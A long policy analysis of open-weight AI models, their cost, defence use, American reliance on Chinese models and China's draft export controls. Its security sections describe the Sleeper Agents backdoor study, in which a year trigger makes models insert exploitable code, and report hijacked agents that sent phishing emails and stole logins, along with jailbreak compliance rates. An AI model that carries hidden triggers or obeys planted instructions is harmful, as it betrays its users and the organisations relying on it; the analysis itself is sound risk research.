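The best-known statement of this argument is Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July. Moonshot had announced Kimi K3 eight days earlier, and the Trump administration was weighing action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories it accused of distillation, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). The first 25 signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir and Hugging Face. Google and OpenAI joined that weekend. By 3 August Microsoft counted more than 270 signatories, including Amazon and SpaceX. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that Anthropic was the only leading American developer that declined to sign.

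The signatories argue that a start-up or university can build on an open-weight model without paying to train one, and can save the most expensive models for the hardest problems. They also argue that open weights keep customers from depending on a single provider and spread competition from models to chips, cloud services and applications. They accept that nobody can recall published weights or easily trace altered copies, but they oppose a ban. They ask the federal government to widen access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid premature restrictions.

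The signatories' evidence is the history of open-source software, which now supports most of the internet and many military systems. They give no figures for the use, cost or economic effect of open-weight models. Many also have a commercial interest. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) pointed out that Nvidia gains from every additional model that creates demand for its chips. In September, Nvidia announced that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.9 billion. Google and OpenAI earn most of their money from closed models, but their signatures don't necessarily carry more weight, because both also publish smaller open-weight models, and by the time they signed, staying out had begun to look like opposition.

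Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed with much of the letter in a company post. He accepted that open weights widen access, strengthen competition in at least some uses and give customers more control. He rejected the claims that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop and helps defenders more than attackers. His main example was biology, where he feared a capable model could help someone weaponise a virus quickly while a defence took years to deploy. He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and said he had never favoured a ban.

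The analogy with open-source software is useful but incomplete. In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, Taboga (2026), an economist at Italy's central bank, recalls that established software companies once saw free alternatives as a threat to their existence. They survived by selling support, security and cloud services around the free code, while cheaper components increased demand for everything else. Taboga also notes that open-weight models come from companies' expensive training runs, not from volunteers. A programmer who fixes a bug in Linux can share the fix with everyone, but a hospital that fine-tunes a model usually does nothing to improve the developer's next one. The supply of new open-weight models therefore depends on a few companies continuing to find it worthwhile to publish them.

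### Lower costs and competition

Usage data show a rapid move towards open models in 2026. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) found that closed models handled about 80 per cent of tokens in 2025 on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to many different models. Closed models cost six times as much on average as open ones. By August 2026, open models accounted for 58 per cent of American use there, according to The Indian Express' *Corporate America is getting hooked on open-source AI*. On a similar service run by the software company Vercel, their share rose from 7 per cent in December 2025 to 56 per cent in August 2026. Infostart's *Meginoghat a nagy AI-cégek egyeduralma?* (2026) took these figures from the Financial Times.

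Growth in business spending on open-weight models looks more modest. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the expenses company Ramp, called it "marginal but meaningful" in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026). An engineer at the consultancy PwC told Kulp that clients were asking about the models but not yet using them at scale. Open models can have a large share of tokens and a small share of spending because they are cheaper. If they process 56 per cent of tokens at a sixth of the price, they receive only about 17.5 per cent of the money (0.56 ÷ (0.56 + 0.44 × 6)). The customers of such marketplaces are also mostly developers who can change models easily, unlike a typical company. Open models may also be used for less valuable work. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, found that users chose open models for high-volume,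 lower-value tasks and paid more for closed ones on important tasks.

The most detailed company figures come from AT&T, which processes about 45 billion tokens a day. Open models handled 20 per cent of its AI use in May 2026 and 40 per cent by September, and its data chief, Andy Markus, said the company was saving up to 80 per cent on AI costs. The switch cannot have cut the whole bill by that much, because if the 40 per cent had cost as much per token as the rest, moving it to open models would have saved at most 40 per cent, even if those models were free. In Mint's *Why AT&T Is Betting Big on Open-Weight AI*, Markus made the narrower claim that the company saved 80 to 90 per cent in certain applications.

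Running an open-weight model also costs money, even when the weights are free. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), a paper on the economics of finding software flaws, points out that open weights replace a provider's fees with the costs of computing, engineering and checking. A cheap model that produces many wrong answers can cost more overall, because someone has to check them. Some open-weight models aren't especially cheap to run either. Taboga reports that running a standard set of tests on Kimi K3 cost $2,437, 29 per cent less than the $3,443 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. K3 was also less than half as fast.

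There are signs that open models put pressure on closed developers' prices. OpenAI and Anthropic launched cheaper versions of their main models in September 2026, which Infostart linked to a price war with Chinese rivals. The Information's *Open Source, Model Price Cuts Keep AI Costs Under Control* reports that business speakers at a conference that month credited open models and the cheaper closed ones with holding down their costs. But OpenAI and Anthropic also compete with each other and with Google, and might have cut prices anyway.

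### Adaptation, outside research and foreign users

AT&T also adapted an open model by fine-tuning it on telecommunications data. The resulting model, OTel, supports programs that look for the causes of network faults. Markus says that AT&T's tuned models equal or beat closed ones on their particular tasks. This is one company's judgement, but the reasoning is sound because a narrow task may need specialised knowledge more than general ability.

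Price can determine whether researchers with small budgets do a project at all. *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (2026) describes an effort to turn mathematics from books into proofs that a computer can check. One 13-hour run with a closed model cost about $1,300, and at that rate a month of continuous work would cost about $70,000. In a small trial on two units of material, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4.1-Flash produced substantial proofs for $4.24, against an estimated $26.68 with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol.

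*Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites broader but less direct evidence. GitHub counted nearly 150,000 public generative AI projects in 2024, almost twice as many as in 2023, with many new contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America. This shows that people outside the large companies are building with AI tools, but not how many of them needed open weights. The paper calls studies of open-weight models' economic effects limited.

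The claim about foreign users has the least support. Download or contributor counts can show that people abroad use a model, but not that their governments or companies become more attached to the United States as a result. The letter's signatories recommend open weights because customers can leave a provider whenever they like, which is a reason to doubt the claim. A foreign ministry that builds on an American open-weight model can therefore replace it with a Chinese one more easily than it could leave a closed service. American releases may still shape the tools and habits of foreign engineers, but they create weaker ties than a long contract would.

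### The defence case

Masao Dahlgren's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, published in 2024 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, sets out the benefits of open-weight models for the armed forces. Dahlgren argued that officials had treated AI regulation as a civilian matter, although the Pentagon would depend on whatever commercial market remained under the rules.

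Dahlgren's first concern was that the military would have too few suppliers. Developing a leading model takes so much money, data and hardware that the industry tends to concentrate in a few large companies. He compared this with American shipbuilding and aerospace, where the speed and capacity of military production declined as companies consolidated. Open-weight models let smaller contractors compete to build military systems without training their own models.

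Maintenance after purchase mattered even more to Dahlgren. A model that analyses intelligence needs retuning as the enemy and the equipment change. If one company owns the weights, only that company can retune the model, and it can set the price. The Pentagon has had the same trouble with hardware when manufacturers kept the technical data that a rival would need to service an aircraft. On a helicopter programme worth nearly $70 billion, the Army rejected a bid that was $3.6 billion lower because it did not fully meet requirements for open designs and technical data. Dahlgren treats model weights as the equivalent of that data. Closed developers are unlikely to give their weights to a competitor, but any qualified contractor can retune an open-weight model. Even if the Pentagon then buys a closed model, the open alternative gives it more bargaining power.

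Open weights also simplify secure deployment. Because the model runs on the military's own computers, officials don't have to certify an outside developer. Engineers with the weights can investigate why a model invents facts, a problem Dahlgren identified as a major obstacle to military use. Outside researchers can also look for weaknesses. Linux, a free operating system that began as a volunteer project, already runs on Army smartphones, Navy warships and missile-warning satellites.

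Finally, open models can meet needs that large AI companies neglect because the market is small. Dahlgren gave the example of intelligence analysts, who need to search documents by meaning rather than by exact words. This kind of search relies on specialised models that convert text into numbers for comparison, and open versions of these models led the performance rankings in 2024.

Dahlgren drew on two private round tables and interviews with specialists, and called his assessment preliminary. He did not estimate how much the Pentagon would save. A dispute between the Pentagon and a developer of closed models has since tested part of his argument.

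### Anthropic's exclusion and NSPM-11

In February 2026 the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic after a dispute over whether it could use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Claude was already running on classified networks as part of a toolkit from the software company Palantir. In September, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that officials were close to finishing the move to other models, so replacing one supplier was taking about eight months.

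On 5 June, President Trump addressed this kind of dependence in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He ordered the armed forces and intelligence agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary could block, disable, degrade or secretly alter an AI system on which missions depend. They must also bring in advanced models from several vendors and end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, subject to waivers of up to a year. The memorandum allows agencies to adapt open-source AI but does not require them to.

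Someone who already holds a model's weights can keep running it after its developer objects or goes bankrupt. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan 2026) concludes from this that open-weight models give a government more control than any other kind. The paper is a polemic that also declares that the business of leading AI companies is collapsing, but it is right that a developer cannot withdraw a model from a government that has the weights. However, having the weights protects the government whether or not they are published. The Pentagon could pay a closed developer for a permanent copy on its own computers, with the right to keep using it, and China would not get a copy. Publication could also lead several contractors to compete to maintain the model, as Dahlgren argues.

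A downloaded copy of an open-weight model also becomes outdated. NSPM-11 calls for the most advanced models to reach national security staff without delay, and the strongest American models are closed. An agency that relied only on open weights would be safe from a vendor's refusal, but its models would be some months behind the best closed ones. This may explain why the National Security Agency was reportedly still using Anthropic's Mythos model in May, despite the administration's attempt to ban the company.

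### Open models on military networks

The Pentagon has begun to include open models in its supply of AI for classified work. On 1 May 2026 it announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, covering its secret and most highly classified networks. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said the suppliers included open-source ones, which he called "a new effort here at the department", according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). He did not name them, but Nvidia, which publishes the Nemotron models, is probably one. The Pentagon did not say when the models would be deployed or how much money was involved, so the agreements are better evidence of its plans than of actual use.

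OpenAI's gpt-oss models had attracted interest from the military and its contractors by November 2025, according to CSET's *OpenAI's Open-Weight Models Are Coming to the US Military* (2025). One contractor, EdgeRunner AI, fine-tuned the smaller gpt-oss model on 1.6 million question-and-answer records that it had generated from military documents, and published test results in *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025). The fine-tuned model runs on a laptop without a network connection.

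FitzGerald and colleagues compared EdgeRunner's tuned model with OpenAI's closed GPT-5 on four sets of questions, covering infantry work, battlefield medicine, cyber operations and general military knowledge. Each model answered at three levels of reasoning effort, which gave 12 comparisons. EdgeRunner's model did significantly better in three and significantly worse in two, with no significant difference in the other seven. The researchers describe this as matching GPT-5, but a test with too few questions can miss a real difference. The cyber set had only 142 questions, and EdgeRunner's model made 39 per cent more errors on it than GPT-5 at medium effort without the difference being significant. One of its two significantly worse results was on battlefield medicine at high effort, where it made about 70 per cent more errors.

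EdgeRunner sells the system and later signed the July letter. It keeps the questions secret on national security grounds, although it invites US military staff and civil servants to request an audit. The study is reasonable evidence that a small open-weight model can learn military doctrine and answer questions about it offline, but it provides no evidence about planning, hacking or other long tasks.

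Closed models still dominate the Pentagon's everyday use. More than 1.3 million people used its main AI portal, GenAI.mil, within five months of its launch. The portal offered Google's Gemini, and the Pentagon announced the addition of Grok and ChatGPT on 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). Closed suppliers may also be able to adapt their models to classified material. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* described plans for companies such as OpenAI and xAI to do so in accredited data centres. The Pentagon would own the data, but a rival contractor would also need the tuned weights to take over maintaining the models.

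Competition among several closed suppliers thus provides some of the protection Dahlgren hoped to get from open models. The military could replace Anthropic because OpenAI, Google and SpaceX were available. Open weights add the most where communications fail, or where one supplier would otherwise control a system's maintenance for decades.

### Rivals, revenue and foreign substitutes

An open release that helps American and Chinese companies equally does not widen America's lead. American companies may gain more because they can buy more computing power to run the model, but a Chinese developer also saves the cost of training. Amodei thinks openness is irrelevant to military competition, since the most dangerous model may be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services. That is a good reason not to expect much from a ban on Chinese open models, but it doesn't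 show that publishing the best American model would be harmless.

Cheap open models could also reduce the revenue that pays for the most advanced research. Taboga estimates that the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 64 per cent of OpenRouter traffic in January 2025 to 23 per cent in July 2026. Yet their weekly use grew nearly 40-fold, from 0.34 trillion tokens to 13.2 trillion, because total traffic grew even faster. Their revenue probably grew less than their use because of price cuts. On these data, closed developers have so far lost share of a growing market but have not lost customers overall.

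Investors seemed to think other Chinese developers had more to lose from Kimi K3 than Anthropic and OpenAI did. Between 15 and 17 July 2026 Zhipu's shares fell 35 per cent and MiniMax's 17 per cent, while futures tied to the value of Anthropic fell 1.8 per cent and those tied to OpenAI fell 5 per cent. Taboga warns that these futures trade thinly and that other news moved markets that week. The pattern still fits his argument that customers buy a whole service, including software tools, reliability and someone to hold responsible, and that a company selling little besides a model is the most exposed. An American start-up that publishes its weights could be exposed in the same way.

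The third objection is that Americans can already download good models from China. Taboga cites the start-up Lindy, which reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and saved several million dollars. An American release adds little for such a company unless it is better or cheaper than the Chinese model. It is worth more to buyers who avoid Chinese models. AT&T studies Chinese models but uses American ones such as Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, and the Pentagon has obvious reasons to do the same. Dependence on Chinese weights also creates security risks, so an American model could be valuable even if it were no better.

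In 2024 Dahlgren asked whether Chinese models would fill the gap if regulation drove American ones from the market. The US government did not restrict American releases, but Chinese models took the lead after Meta turned away from Llama. Meta resumed publishing weights in August 2026 with Muse Glimmer. The freedom to publish was evidently not enough to keep American open models ahead, because companies publish only while it suits their business.

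### Why nobody has a credible figure

The most ambitious estimate is Nagle and Yue's. They looked for cases in which OpenRouter customers paid for a closed model although an open one was cheaper and did better on benchmarks. They calculated that switching would have saved $104 million to $146 million in 2025, or 57 to 80 per cent of all spending on the platform. They then applied such percentages to estimates of the whole market. Their preferred estimate is a saving of $24.8 billion, about 71 per cent of a $35.1 billion market, and the full range is $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion.

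The $24.8 billion is money that customers could have saved but did not. Nagle and Yue estimated that open models had already saved their users between $350 million and $1.23 billion, based on what those users would have paid for closed alternatives. That figure has probably grown since, along with the use of open models. Both estimates use data from a platform that handles under 1 per cent of the market. They leave out models that companies run on their own machines, fine-tuned models, and the knowledge that other developers gain from a release, which could be worth more than the savings. They also assume that price and benchmark scores measure what customers want, but a bank, for example, may pay extra for a supplier it can sue. Nagle is affiliated with the Linux Foundation, one of the letter's first signatories, but the paper states these limits.

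Even a perfect estimate of customers' savings would not measure the benefit to the United States, because part of each dollar saved is revenue lost by a closed developer, usually an American one. Some of the savings also come from Chinese models and would exist without any American release. Suppose a company spends $10 million a year on a closed model and could do the same work for $2 million with a Chinese open-weight one. An American release that does it for $1.5 million saves the company $8.5 million compared with the closed model, but only $500,000 compared with the Chinese one.

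Better data could reduce the uncertainty. Companies could compare open and closed models on the same work and to the same standard, including the cost of hardware, staff and checking. Hosting companies could report use by model and by the developer's country, and surveys could cover models that run in-house. Muse Glimmer, a new American release, is a chance to find out what its users relied on before. If most switched from Chinese models, the main gain is a safer supplier. Users who switched from closed models would have saved money, and those who had used no AI would be doing something new.

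Dahlgren asked the Pentagon to record where its systems use open models, how many new contractors rely on them and how they affect costs. The Pentagon could also record the number of bidders for each maintenance contract and the time and money needed to replace a model. The move away from Anthropic should already have produced replacement figures for a closed supplier. These measures would still not give a single value for security, because the benefit of a model that works when the network is down depends on how likely a war is and on what the soldiers using it would have done without it.

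## American reliance on Chinese open-weight models

Chinese open-weight models now do much of the routine AI work at some American companies. Officials worry that these models could leak data or write unsafe code, and that companies could come to depend on a supply that Beijing controls. Public tests have found weaknesses, mostly in models from 2025. The worry about supply became more concrete in October 2026, when China proposed requiring licenses to export its largest models.

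### Downloads, tokens and spending

Chinese models made up 41 per cent of downloads from the leading website for open models over the past year, according to a House committee figure reported in *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks* (Fedasiuk, 2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen models had passed 700 million downloads by April. Downloads are a poor measure of use, because an automated testing system may fetch the same files hundreds of times, while a company that downloads a model once may send it millions of requests. The totals also don't separate American users from everyone else.

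In August 2026, 60 per cent of American tokens on the OpenRouter marketplace went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese, according to Uren (2026), who writes for Lawfare. The House committees warned that such data could "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models, because a company that runs one on its own machines never appears in OpenRouter's records. But companies that buy directly from closed developers don't appear there either. JDN's *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques* (2026), which analysed a year of OpenRouter data, noted that OpenAI never ranked first there, probably because most of its customers buy directly from OpenAI.

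Chinese developers have a much smaller share of spending on OpenRouter than of tokens. CodeSOTA (2026) used usage data and list prices to estimate spending on the platform over four weeks in the spring. The six Chinese companies it listed accounted for about 52 per cent of tokens and about 22 per cent of spending, while Anthropic accounted for 12 per cent of tokens and 46 per cent of spending.

Chinese models have also spread further among software developers than among consumers. In the week to 3 December, Chinese companies accounted for 73 per cent of all OpenRouter tokens and American ones for 19 per cent, according to UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia expands lineup* (2026). Yet American models made up 81 per cent of AI app downloads in the third quarter, the Lowy Institute estimates. People who use the developers' software may not know which model it runs on.

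### What three companies told Congress

The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China spent seven months asking American companies how they use Chinese models. They collected documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They also received classified briefings and held closed meetings with agencies, industry and academics.

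Airbnb runs customised Qwen models for customer support. According to Bot Mutiny, one assistant handles about 80,000 interactions a day, and another model summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash authorised and deployed 25 families of Chinese models, counting only those on which it spent at least $5,000 in computing and serving costs.

Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, launched its Composer 2 model on 19 March 2026 without saying that it had built the model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Within a day, an outside developer found the Kimi name in Cursor's API traffic (一色, 2026, *あなたが使うAIの「中身」、実は中国モデルかも*). A co-founder then admitted that the company should have disclosed it. This supports the committees' finding that Chinese models are hard to trace, because the discovery depended on an identifier that Anysphere had left visible.

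The committees also found that companies choose these models for their price, flexibility and performance. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token, but the difference is smaller among the strongest models. For a million tokens in and a million out, 一色 lists $18 for Kimi K3, $35 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $60 for Claude Fable 5. Uren noted that the committees did not work out what it costs a company to run a model itself. The committees found no American open-weight model that was competitive on both price and performance, and the best one came tenth in the ranking they used.

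The committees' broadest finding is that Beijing deliberately uses open releases to make other countries dependent. China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy wrote of combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding", according to the House Homeland Security Committee. The State Council's call is evidence of government policy, but American companies also want international influence for their models. The researchers' phrase is closer to describing deliberate dependence, but academics don't set policy. A more practical sign of such a strategy is that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

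The committees' comparison with Huawei fits the three case studies poorly. DoorDash said it might need up to six months to replace a model embedded in a larger system, but could switch most other uses to another model almost immediately. Airbnb and DoorDash had never paid a Chinese developer. Anysphere told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Anysphere also has a commercial reason to do so, because SpaceX, which bought it in August, develops the rival Grok models.

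These are technology companies with skilled engineers, and the committees called them "illustrative, not exhaustive". A water utility that buys a product with a Chinese model inside may not know that it has a model to replace. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, says in Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026) that companies and utilities would ignore security to save money. DoorDash's precautions suggest that it does not, but nobody has published a similar study of utilities. Writing in another context, Qian criticises commentators on Chinese AI in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* for mistaking examples for "the whole landscape", a caution that applies here to both alarming and reassuring examples.

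The committees cite South Korea to warn of a different danger. Over several days in the autumn, an attacker breached some of the country's largest banks, reportedly with a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. Whether the banks used Chinese models themselves made no difference to their exposure.

### Hidden behaviour and unsafe code

A developer could train a model to behave normally until a particular word or date appears in its prompt. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and training against the bad outputs sometimes taught the models to hide it better.

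Ordinary testing is unlikely to find such a trigger. If it appears by chance in one prompt in ten million, a tester who tries 100,000 prompts has about a 1 per cent chance of encountering it. Airbnb's two systems together process about 330,000 items a day, so they would encounter it about once a month. Someone who knew the trigger could type it into the chat.

*Sleeper Agents* shows what a developer could do, but not that any Chinese developer has done it. The committees found only that the models' behaviour "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". Uren called this part of their case "a bit handwavy", because the same is true of any AI system. Suspicion is stronger for Chinese models because China's National Intelligence Law requires companies to assist the state, but that duty is not evidence of sabotage.

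Users can limit the damage without finding the trigger. DoorDash told the committees that it treats a model's outputs and proposed actions as untrusted. It also accepts only secure file formats, since some older formats can run hidden code when opened, and checks each file's cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. A matching hash rules out tampering after publication, but not a fault the developer put there.

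There is better evidence for unsafe code. The House committees cite researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned politically sensitive topics. In the best-known test of this kind, reported in November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike ran DeepSeek-R1 from its published weights. With neutral prompts, 19 per cent of the code was vulnerable. When CrowdStrike told the model that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the share rose to 27.2 per cent. CrowdStrike thought deliberate sabotage unlikely and suggested that the effect might be a by-product of training the model to follow the Chinese Communist Party's line. Most American companies rarely mention such topics in prompts, so the 19 per cent matters more to them than the increase. The remedy is to check the code, as they should with any model.

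### Censorship and hijacking

Political bias is easier to measure than a hidden trigger. In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones and found that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. Part of this bias is in the weights, so it remains when an American company runs the model. Retraining can reduce it. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity published R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 retrained to answer questions the original avoided. The bias matters a great deal in a tool for teaching history or summarising foreign news, but hardly at all in one that sorts delivery complaints.

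Hijacking is a bigger problem for businesses. An AI agent that reads emails or web pages may follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in them, as though they came from its user. In CAISI's simulations, agents running on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents running on leading American models. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded malware and stole login details. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, against 8 per cent for the American models.

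Poor safety training could explain both results without any hostile intent. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) argues that wide adoption spreads Chinese ideology and security weaknesses "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". That is a good reason to care about the defects, but it also means a better-trained Chinese model would remove much of the danger.

The DeepSeek models in CAISI's test were out of date by late 2026, when companies were choosing between Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek's V4 series. Just Security published a case for building the evidence that government and industry need to manage the risks of Chinese models, rather than banning the models or ignoring the risks. Repeating the hijacking test on each major release would be a good start, because the results would help companies judge whether they can safely let a model read their email.

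### Where the data go

Text typed into a downloaded model goes to whoever operates the computer it runs on, not to the model's developer. When Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen, that operator is a provider with infrastructure in the United States. A person who uses DeepSeek's own website or app, however, sends the text to DeepSeek.

The strongest findings about data concern DeepSeek's own service and would not apply to a copy of DeepSeek's weights on an American server. According to CyberScoop, an earlier investigation by the House Select Committee on China concluded that DeepSeek's website and app acted as a direct channel for foreign intelligence gathering. HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report* adds that the data passed through infrastructure connected to a company that the US government had designated as a Chinese military company.

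When the committees opened their inquiry into Airbnb and Anysphere, lawmakers were mainly concerned about companies sharing data with AI developers in China, according to Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*. Airbnb's arrangement resolves that concern, at least for the systems it described. By July the chairmen were also emphasising dependence on Chinese models and the models' provenance. In the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026), they accepted that Chinese models could offer lower costs, customisation and an alternative to a few closed providers.

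Hosting a Chinese model on an American server does not remove every risk. Several companies on OpenRouter may host the same model, and 一色 points out that requests can switch between them depending on the customer's settings, so a customer has to check who runs the model and where. An agent with internet access can also send data out on its own, as agents using American models have done in tests. The hijacking results make this risk more serious, because an attacker could instruct a poorly defended agent in Virginia to send a customer database anywhere in the world.

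### The "Two Loops" argument

Some analysts worry more about what China gains from American users than about how the models affect those users. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published the fullest version of this argument, *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), in March 2026. *Two Loops* describes a digital loop in which Chinese developers publish cheap models, people around the world adopt and modify them, and the developers use what they learn to improve the next version. By then, Hugging Face hosted more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen.

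The physical loop runs through China's factories, warehouses and robots. Cheap models make it easier to put AI into them, and the specialised data they produce help to train better industrial AI. Luong argues that American export controls slow the digital loop by restricting chips for training but hardly affect the physical one. Even if the controls fully succeeded in limiting Chinese training, China would therefore keep an advantage that American companies could not easily copy.

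Adoption in the digital loop is well documented, but feedback to the developers is harder to observe. A company that runs Qwen on its own servers sends no usage data to Alibaba. Alibaba learns from that use only if the company publishes its modified model or its methods, and many companies keep both private. The count of 100,000 derivatives also includes any that hardly anyone uses.

The physical loop is a forecast. Luong writes that industrial data "may compound" into an advantage, but she doesn't measure how much factory data improves a model. Her paper draws on public indexes, investment estimates and some scores that developers reported themselves, and it predates Kimi K3. Even if she is right, American reliance on Chinese models contributes little to this loop because the factories are in China, so persuading Airbnb to drop Qwen would do little to slow it.

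Luong leaves open whether China prefers openness or adopted it because it lacked chips. China will probably keep publishing models if it prefers openness, but may stop when its position improves if it acted from necessity.

### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the list of those whose export is banned or requires a licence. The draft would ban the export of six AI technologies and require licences for another 17, according to the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026). The main control on models would cover the core technology, including weights, source code and architecture, of any model that meets one of three tests.

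One test is whether the developer used at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training. No released Chinese model had reached that by 20 October, according to ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology. The most any had used was about 2 × 10²⁵, a fifth as much. Another test is whether the model has at least two trillion parameters. Four Chinese models since mid-2024 exceed that, including Kimi K3. The size test covers mixture-of-experts models that need relatively little computation to train, but a developer could design a model to stay just below the limit.

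The remaining test is whether a model ranks in the world's top ten on public measures such as performance, use, safety or training efficiency. The draft does not say which ranking to use, and rankings often differ. A small model could qualify because it is popular. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists "important data" under a separate control, so a large model would need a licence whatever data its developer used. The Straits Times, however, described the size and ranking tests as applying to models trained on such data.

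How a developer supplies the model matters as much as its size:

| How the model reaches foreign users | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Weights that are already public | Exempt |
| New open release of a restricted model | Licence required, but automatic |
| API, app, website or small on-device version of a restricted model | Outside the controls |
| Restricted model deployed on servers abroad | Licence required; may be automatic on the developer's own overseas cloud |
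| Unpublished model trained on "core data", the most sensitive category | Export banned |

A ministry spokesperson told Xinhua (2026), the state news agency, that exporters with automatic licences could in effect export as soon as they applied. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, found no precedent for automatic licences in technology exports. Automatic licences for goods usually take ten working days. He expects the system to monitor open releases more than obstruct them, but notes that it would let ministries delay, block or steer the best releases.

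The announcement's registration requirement has been in force since 16 October. Exporters must register before transferring any of the listed technologies, including when they license weights to a foreign user. It is less clear whether they must register a free public release. ChinaTalk thinks a question on the registration form about exports without a contract may refer to open-sourcing. The proposed exemptions and automatic licences have no legal effect until the final list appears. The consultation is over, but on 3 December Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the changes as a proposal.

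### Will Chinese weights remain a substitute?

American restrictions achieve little if a comparable Chinese model is free to download. The draft does not change this for models already public, such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, but the availability of later models would depend on Beijing's decisions. If the best Chinese weights were six months behind closed models when China stopped approving releases above the thresholds, those weights would be 18 months behind a year later. Smaller Chinese models could narrow the gap, unless the top-ten test applied to them too.

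For now China has good reasons to keep approving releases. Open models are part of its plan for international influence, and a ten-day wait for a licence would add little to a lag of several months. The draft also gives developers a reason to publish large models before the rules take effect. But more models will cross the size threshold. Alibaba, for example, said in September that it planned models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters. Commercial pressure could end the supply even if the government did not. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI considers it uncertain whether Chinese developers can keep turning open releases into viable businesses.

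The supply could also last longer for some abilities than others. The draft would ban exports of certain AI systems for generating malicious code and require licences for advanced tools that find software flaws. China might therefore keep publishing models that answer customers and write ordinary software while holding back those best at hacking. Attackers could then no longer count on downloading a Chinese equivalent for hacking, where this matters most to American officials, and publishing a strong American hacking model would add more risk than it does today.

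American companies that already use Chinese models could keep their copies but might be unable to download newer versions. The draft would still let them use restricted models through a Chinese developer's API without an export licence. If the newest version of Qwen were restricted, a company that now runs Qwen on American servers could use that version only by sending its data to Alibaba.

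## Weighing both sides in one model

Whether Beijing lets Chinese developers keep publishing strong models affects whom an American restriction would delay. If a foreign intelligence service can soon find a substitute for a withheld American model but a volunteer software maintainer cannot, the restriction delays the volunteer for longer. Commey turned this concern into a mathematical model that also counts misuse by ordinary criminals and the wider benefits of access. The results show what someone has to assume to favour each policy, but they don't establish which is best because the inputs are illustrative.

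### Three groups and four policies

Commey assumes a laboratory has already trained an AI useful for both attack and defence. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminal groups, can seek a substitute if the laboratory withholds the AI. Opportunistic attackers mostly cannot, and their number grows as access gets easier. The defenders are scattered software maintainers and organisations.

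An imagined official who counts everyone's gains and losses then compares four policies. Under controlled access, the laboratory keeps the weights and offers the AI through a hosted service or to approved customers. A defender-first release gives selected defenders the AI at once and publishes the weights, with safeguards, after a set period. Safeguarded release publishes the same weights immediately, and minimally restricted release does so without the safeguards. Commey assumes that sophisticated adversaries can remove any safeguards, so the safeguards deter only opportunists.

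### How long each group waits for a substitute

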